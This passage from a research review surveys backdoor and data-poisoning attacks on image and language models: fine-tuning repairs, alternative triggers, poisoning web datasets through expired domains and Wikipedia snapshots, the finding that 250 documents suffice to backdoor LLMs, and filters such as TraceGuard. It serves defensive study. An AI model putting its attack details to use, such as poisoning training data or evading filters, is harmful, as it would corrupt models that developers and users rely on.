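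False alarms also matter on a large model-sharing site. If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, a scanner with a 4.2 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 42 clean models for each backdoored one it found. The site would need a second, slower test to tell them apart.

### Fine-tuning on clean images

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Wang, Li and Wong tested three newer forms of fine-tuning, called FE-tuning, FT-init and FST, using a clean set 2 percent the size of the training set, or about 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. Their paper's main text and appendix describe the methods differently, so it is unclear exactly which parts of the network each one retrains.

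The table gives LIRA's clean accuracy and then its attack success, in percent, before and after each repair.

| Dataset | Before | After FE-tuning | After FT-init | After FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1 / 100 | 91.4 / 2.2 | 96.5 / 1.7 | 96.8 / 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.2 / 95.2 | 72.4 / 4.1 | 82.4 / 2.9 | 82.1 / 9.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 84.1 / 100 | 5.8 / 0.4 | 74.8 / 1.8 | 74.8 / 10.7 |

The repair nearly removes the backdoor in every case, but it lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.8 to 15.8 percentage points, and FE-tuning leaves a useless classifier on Tiny ImageNet. The table leaves out the traffic signs, where LIRA's model was useless before any repair.

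WaveAttack, which also optimises its trigger, did little better. With 5 percent of the training images poisoned, its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100 to 13.8 percent after FST, while clean accuracy fell from 89.1 to 74.1 percent. Wang, Li and Wong write that FST reduced the success rate of every existing attack in their main comparison to single digits. WaveAttack's result is an exception, but it does not change the overall pattern.

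Optimised triggers were not especially hard to remove in these tests. On the traffic signs, SSBA still succeeded about 90 percent of the time after FE-tuning and 88 percent after FT-init. A blended-in picture succeeded 85 percent of the time after FE-tuning and 63 percent after FT-init. WaveAttack's success rate fell below 1 percent after either repair. FST removed all three almost completely.

Wang, Li and Wong think fine-tuning works because the network places most triggered images near clean ones in its representation space, so training on clean images also changes its response to triggered ones. They designed an attack to avoid this, and it survived fine-tuning much better than the others, so a defender cannot assume a repair will always work.

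They had an interest in showing that rival attacks are fragile, and the designers of those attacks had the opposite interest. Abad and colleagues, who were promoting neither side, found that brief fine-tuning without pruning reduced the success rates of WaNet and SSBA to roughly 10 percent. But they had planted these backdoors by retraining only part of a ready-made network, which may have made the backdoors easier to remove.

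The experiments with newer fine-tuning methods do not cover COMBAT. Huynh and colleagues describe only the pruning step of fine-pruning, so their result gives little evidence of how well COMBAT would survive further training on clean images.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Researchers usually judge a repair by whether the original trigger still works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* argues that this test is not enough, because many different changes to an image can activate the same backdoor.

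The researchers first measured what a trigger does to a model's representations. They subtracted the average representation of clean images, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$, from that of triggered images, $\mu_{\text{trig}}$, and kept only the direction of the difference:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

In a BadNets model, moving the representations of 100 clean images along $d$ without adding the patch raised the average probability of the target class from 7 percent to about 90 percent at six tenths of the distance and to nearly 100 percent at the full distance. The patch is therefore only one way to produce the shift.

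They then looked for other small image changes that shift the representation in this direction and make the model choose the target class. They tested these new triggers on models repaired with BAN, which fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD, which fine-tunes it to imitate a clean network. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | New triggers, after BAN | Original, after NAD | New triggers, after NAD |
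|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Blended | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Input-Aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

The paper's introduction reports that new triggers succeed more than 90 percent of the time, but none of these eight results is that high. The gap between the original and new triggers is still large.

The researchers also assumed a defender who had recovered the original trigger and fine-tuned the model on triggered images with correct labels. This reduced the success rate of most original triggers to about chance, but the new triggers often still worked. Fine-tuning did not fully remove even the original trigger for Input-Aware, probably because that attack uses a different trigger for each image.

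They conclude that detection is easier than people had assumed, because a defender can use any change that sets off the backdoor and does not need to find the attacker's exact trigger. This is plausible, but they did not build a detector to test it. They also computed $d$ from images with the original trigger, and a defender usually does not have such images.

A more serious problem is that the new triggers may be ordinary adversarial examples, which would work on a clean model too. The researchers checked that the original triggers did not work on clean models, but they report no such check for the new ones. Huynh and colleagues ran this kind of check for COMBAT.

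The paper's own results are consistent with this concern. With small changes, a standard adversarial search that ignored $d$ succeeded at least 97 percent of the time on the BadNets, WaNet and Blended models for CIFAR-10. It succeeded only 22 percent of the time on the Input-Aware model, but 94 percent when the changes could be four times as large. Without the same search on clean models, nobody can tell how much of this success depends on the backdoors.

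An attacker would also need the repaired model's weights to compute a separate trigger for each image, as the researchers did. They have not yet tested whether a trigger computed on one model works on another.

The fine-tuning results for LIRA don't show whether the backdoor itself was gone, because Wang, Li and Wong measured only the original trigger function. To find out, they would have had to search for new triggers on both the repaired model and a clean one, and compare how easily the search succeeded.

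## Evidence from web data, language models and reported incidents

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers used small, tidy image sets and assumed that the attacker could alter some of the images. Large models train on text and images from websites that strangers control, so those results matter for them only if an outsider can get poisoned examples into the training data.

### Access to web-scale data

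Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten public image datasets that consist of web addresses with captions or names. The maintainers do not distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so each user downloads them from the original sites. If a site's owner has since let the domain name lapse, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture.

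The researchers looked up every domain name in these datasets from two data centres, in May and August 2022. They counted a name as expired only if all four lookups found nothing, and as buyable only if a registrar listed it for sale. In LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, 0.71 percent of the images were on expired domains. At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01 percent of the set, or about 40,000 images, would have cost less than $60 a year.

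People still download the old datasets, so an attacker who buys the expired domains they link to could poison new copies. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests for a year, answering each with an error message instead of a picture. They counted at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month, and more than 800 downloads in total that an attacker could have poisoned.

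They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025 percent of the set, and trained an image-text model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wanted 60 percent of the time. This shows that a tiny share of web data can change a model, but because the attack was targeted poisoning without a trigger, it doesn't show how well a backdoor would work.

The buyer of a domain controls the pictures but not the captions. This counts as clean-label poisoning under NIST's definition, which depends on whether the attacker controls the labels. But the buyer can swap in any picture, so the caption may no longer match. A person would notice the mismatch, but nobody looks through 400 million images, and Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks on such data do not need to look harmless. Labels that match the content are more useful to an attacker when people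 check the data, as they might with a small fine-tuning set.

Some of the maintainers have since improved their security. Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum, for each image. Carlini and colleagues also gave the most popular download program an option to discard images whose hash does not match. But three datasets published after the first version of their paper have no hashes.

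The check also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Many sites resize or re-encode their images for ordinary reasons, which changes the hash. A matching hash also shows only that an image has not changed since the maintainer recorded the hash, so an image poisoned before then would pass.

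Text datasets have a similar weakness. Many include Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule. Even if editors revert vandalism within minutes, a snapshot taken before then will contain it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from the edit history that a well-timed attacker could have poisoned 6.5 percent of English articles. They made no edits themselves and expect blocks and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure. They suggested that Wikipedia hold each snapshot long enough to add trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it.

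### Correct labels in text

In text classification, as in image classification, the label is a class. A correctly labelled poisoned example might be a harmless tweet with the trigger added and the label "not hateful".

A chat model learns from pairs of requests and responses, and the response serves as the label. Correctness is a matter of degree, since a response can be accurate and relevant but still slanted. Pretraining, where a language model learns to predict each piece of a text from what came before, has no separate label, so the closest equivalent to a correct label is a document that a reader would find unremarkable.

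Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, measured how well correctly labelled poisoned examples work against text classifiers. They tested four classifiers on two sets of film reviews and one of online comments, using four hand-designed triggers, such as an added sentence or a Biblical style. With 2 percent of the training set poisoned, the average attack success rate across 48 combinations was 42.2 percent when they chose the examples to poison at random and 67.7 percent when they chose examples that were hard for a surrogate model to classify. *Wicked Oddities* reports the same pattern for images.

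Success rates varied widely around the averages. With the same classifier and the better choice of examples, the Biblical style succeeded 99 percent of the time on long film reviews but 31 percent on short ones. This may be because a long review has more text in which the style can appear.

The gain from choosing examples deliberately rather than at random may be smaller than it looks. In several runs, attack success was zero and clean accuracy was exactly 86.0 percent on the comments, or 49.9 percent on the two-class short reviews. A classifier that gives every input the same answer could score this way, so some of these may be failed training runs rather than failed attacks. Such runs are more common with random choice, which lowers its average attack success.

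Kirci and Gursoy also tested BITE, an existing attack that keeps the labels correct and chooses its trigger words by optimisation, making them the closest thing in the study to a learned trigger. BITE succeeded between 39 and 87 percent of the time. Hand-designed triggers placed in well-chosen examples did better on average for both sets of reviews and worse for the comments. As with the checkerboard pattern for images, a trigger did not have to be learned to work well. Kirci and Gursoy did not filter the data or ask anyone to inspect it, so their results do not show how easily a defender would find the poisoned examples.

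### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to poison a fixed percentage of a language model's training data. For a large model, that would mean an enormous amount of text. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

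The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

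Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, and by the end of training it rose by over 200. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

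All these experiments used a fixed phrase as the trigger, not a learned one. The poisons were also easy to recognise, since a reader would notice a document that turns into gibberish, and a harmful answer stands out in a dataset where the model otherwise refuses such requests. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors" in its summary. The result is therefore strong evidence about how little data a simple backdoor needs, but not about learned triggers or inconspicuous poisons.

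It is also unclear whether such a backdoor would still work in a released product. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that companies apply afterwards.

Filtering becomes harder if the number of poisons stays the same while datasets grow. With 250 poisons among 250 million documents, a filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of clean documents would flag about 2.5 million of them. The guarantee that spectral signatures will work would apply only if the averages of the clean and poisoned groups were about 2,400 standard deviations apart.

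Some poisons for language models do not contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues describe work by Bouaziz and others, who used optimisation to make a model learn a response to a particular prompt that never appears in its training text. Searching the text for the prompt would therefore find nothing. Sleeper Agent takes a similar approach with images.

### Filters for captioned images

An image-text dataset is too large for people to check every caption, but a program can do a version of the same job. CLIPScore uses a pretrained model to measure how well each picture matches its text and removes the worst matches. TraceGuard, a filter from Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, compares each pair with the rest of the dataset instead. One of its six measures is

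$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \big\langle e(y_i),\, e(y_j) \big\rangle$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of the $k$ pictures most similar to picture $i$, $y_i$ is the text that goes with picture $i$, and $e$ turns a text into a representation. The angle brackets measure how similar two representations are. A low value means that the text is unlike the texts of similar pictures. Other measures look for phrases that recur across the dataset, or test whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit in better. TraceGuard ranks the pairs in several ways, looks for those near the top of more than one ranking, and decides how many to remove without knowing the poisoning rate.

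Li and colleagues tested it on 19 attacks. On average, it found 98.4 percent of the poisons and removed 5.4 percent of the clean examples. The table shows the percentage of poisons each filter found for five of the attacks.

| Attack | CLIPScore | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Patch Backdoor | 97.4 | 100 |
| Targeted Poisoning | 100 | 100 |
| Shadowcast | 0 | 100 |
| MP-Nav | 0 | 100 |
| CBV | 7.6 | 90.0 |

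CLIPScore removed about 5 percent of the clean pairs each time, so it did little or no better than chance on the last three attacks. Shadowcast and MP-Nav use pairs that each look plausible. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), some of whom developed CBV, say in *HalluProbe* that it keeps its labels correct. The annotators in the Meta-Sift study had the same weakness as CLIPScore. TraceGuard's results show that poisons can pass a check of each pair and still stand out when a program compares many pairs.

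A learned trigger did not prevent detection either. TraceGuard found 99.2 percent of BadCLIP's poisoned examples, even though BadCLIP uses an optimised visual trigger. After retraining on the filtered data, attack success fell from 67 percent to 0.06 percent. The clearest sign of this attack was that the target text recurred in many of the poisoned examples, which does not depend on how the trigger looks.

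After filtering, 17 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 10 percent of the time. Two of those 17, including CBV, had succeeded less than 5 percent of the time before filtering, so the CBV result is little evidence of whether filtering stops an effective attack with correct labels. Against another attack, ToxicTextCLIP, the filter found 91 percent of the poisons, yet attack success went from 93.1 to 94.0 percent. In a separate test, removing every poison reduced success to 1.6 percent, so the 9 percent that the filter missed were enough for the attack to work.

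TraceGuard also removes examples from unpoisoned data. It removed between 5 and 10 percent of the examples in three unpoisoned datasets that each came from a single source. In an unpoisoned mixture of several sources, it removed 20 percent, including 41 percent of the examples from one source and 6 percent from another. Web data is also a mixture of sources, so the 20 percent figure is probably more relevant. A company that was never attacked could therefore lose much of its data from one unusual source.

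TraceGuard's performance also varied with the dataset. When Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate of one attack, BadCLIP++, TraceGuard missed every poisoned example at each of the four rates they tried below 5 percent. But it found all of them in the main experiment, where the reported removal figures imply a rate of about 0.3 percent, so something other than the rate must matter, perhaps which clean examples are in the dataset. In one case, changing the pretrained model that computes the representations reduced the share of BadCLIP++ poisons found from 100 to 1 percent. In some tests, an attacker who knew how TraceGuard worked could also evade it.

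*HalluProbe* tests trained models that generate text from images. It adds noise to ordinary images, so that the model relies more on learned word patterns, and collects the words that the image does not support. These words vary in a clean model, but the attacker's target word tends to recur in a backdoored one, so the method measures the gap in frequency between the two most common words. *HalluProbe* reports more than 90 percent accuracy across six attacks and three models. The tests concentrated on attacks that change labels, however, so this result is weak evidence that the method can detect correctly labelled poisons.

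### Filters for contributed text

Companies also fine-tune language models on conversations that users contribute. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested whether existing filters could find malicious contributions. Their poisons were meant to make a model leak other people's contributions rather than to plant a backdoor with a trigger, but detecting either kind is much the same task, since a filter has to find a few examples that look like ordinary, relevant questions and answers.

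The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried three programs that look for unusual text. Each program examined the questions and answers separately and together. The researchers also asked a language model to judge each question-answer pair for quality and safety.

The best result came from running a program called CVDD on the answers alone. It found 38.8 percent of the poisons, and 36.9 percent of what it flagged was poisoned. Furukawa and Oprea write that most of the ten tests detected no poison at all, but their table shows this for only five. In three of the others, including the language model's, about 2 percent of the flagged examples were poisoned, the same as picking at random would give.

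The three programs performed poorly even though the researchers set them to flag 2 percent of the examples, roughly the true share of poisons, which a real defender would not know. The study shows that ordinary screening can miss poisons that read normally. However, it used one dataset of mathematics questions and tested only general tools for finding odd or low-quality text. It did not test filters designed to find poisoning, such as those in the image experiments.

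### Attacks outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had a new owner since the dataset came out and now served different images. In the smaller of two datasets, they found one such domain with more than ten images, and its new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than four million domains had at least one changed image. The researchers examined a few thousand of these and found nothing malicious.

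The search covered only one way of getting poisoned data into a dataset, and it was better at finding replaced images than slightly altered ones. For LAION-400M, the researchers had only representations of the original images, and they ignored any image whose representation had barely changed. A correctly labelled poison with a faint pattern might well have gone undetected.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. In a talk on the same work, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) said that some 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning had appeared but there were "almost no 'real' attacks". None of this work describes a deployed system with a learned-trigger backdoor or a backdoor that came from correctly labelled data.

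TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists who hope to make chatbots useless by poisoning their training data. This is evidence that they intend to do so, but not that they have succeeded, and people would notice a useless model much sooner than one with a backdoor. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run malicious code. Microsoft published this work as research, and its summary mentions no victim.

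Official guidance treats poisoning as a recognised risk but does not record incidents. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the latest edition of the US taxonomy, gives common terms for attacks and describes ways to reduce the risk. NIST published it in March 2025 and has since posted a corrected version and noted a further error. OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an entry in an international policy database, still described the March 2025 edition in May 2026.

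A lack of known cases is limited evidence that these attacks are rare, because victims don't usually notice them. Even when someone uses the trigger, the wrong answer looks like any other mistake, and a company that found a backdoor might not disclose it. Crude attacks are also more likely to be discovered than careful ones, so even a long list of incidents could leave out the kinds that are hardest to detect.

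A simple calculation shows how much the silence is worth. Let $d$ be the chance that someone would discover and report a real attack. If nobody has reported one, then

$$\text{odds of an attack, given no report} = (1 - d) \times \text{odds beforehand}$$

assuming that there are no false reports. If $d$ is 90 percent, someone who began by thinking an attack as likely as not should now put the probability at about 9 percent. If $d$ is 5 percent, the probability falls only from 50 to 49 percent. Nobody has measured $d$ for backdoors, but the detection results suggest that it is low.

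A lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence against many attacks than against one. If each attack had the same 5 percent chance of being discovered, independently of the others, a single attack would stay hidden 95 percent of the time, but 50 attacks would all stay hidden only about 8 percent of the time.
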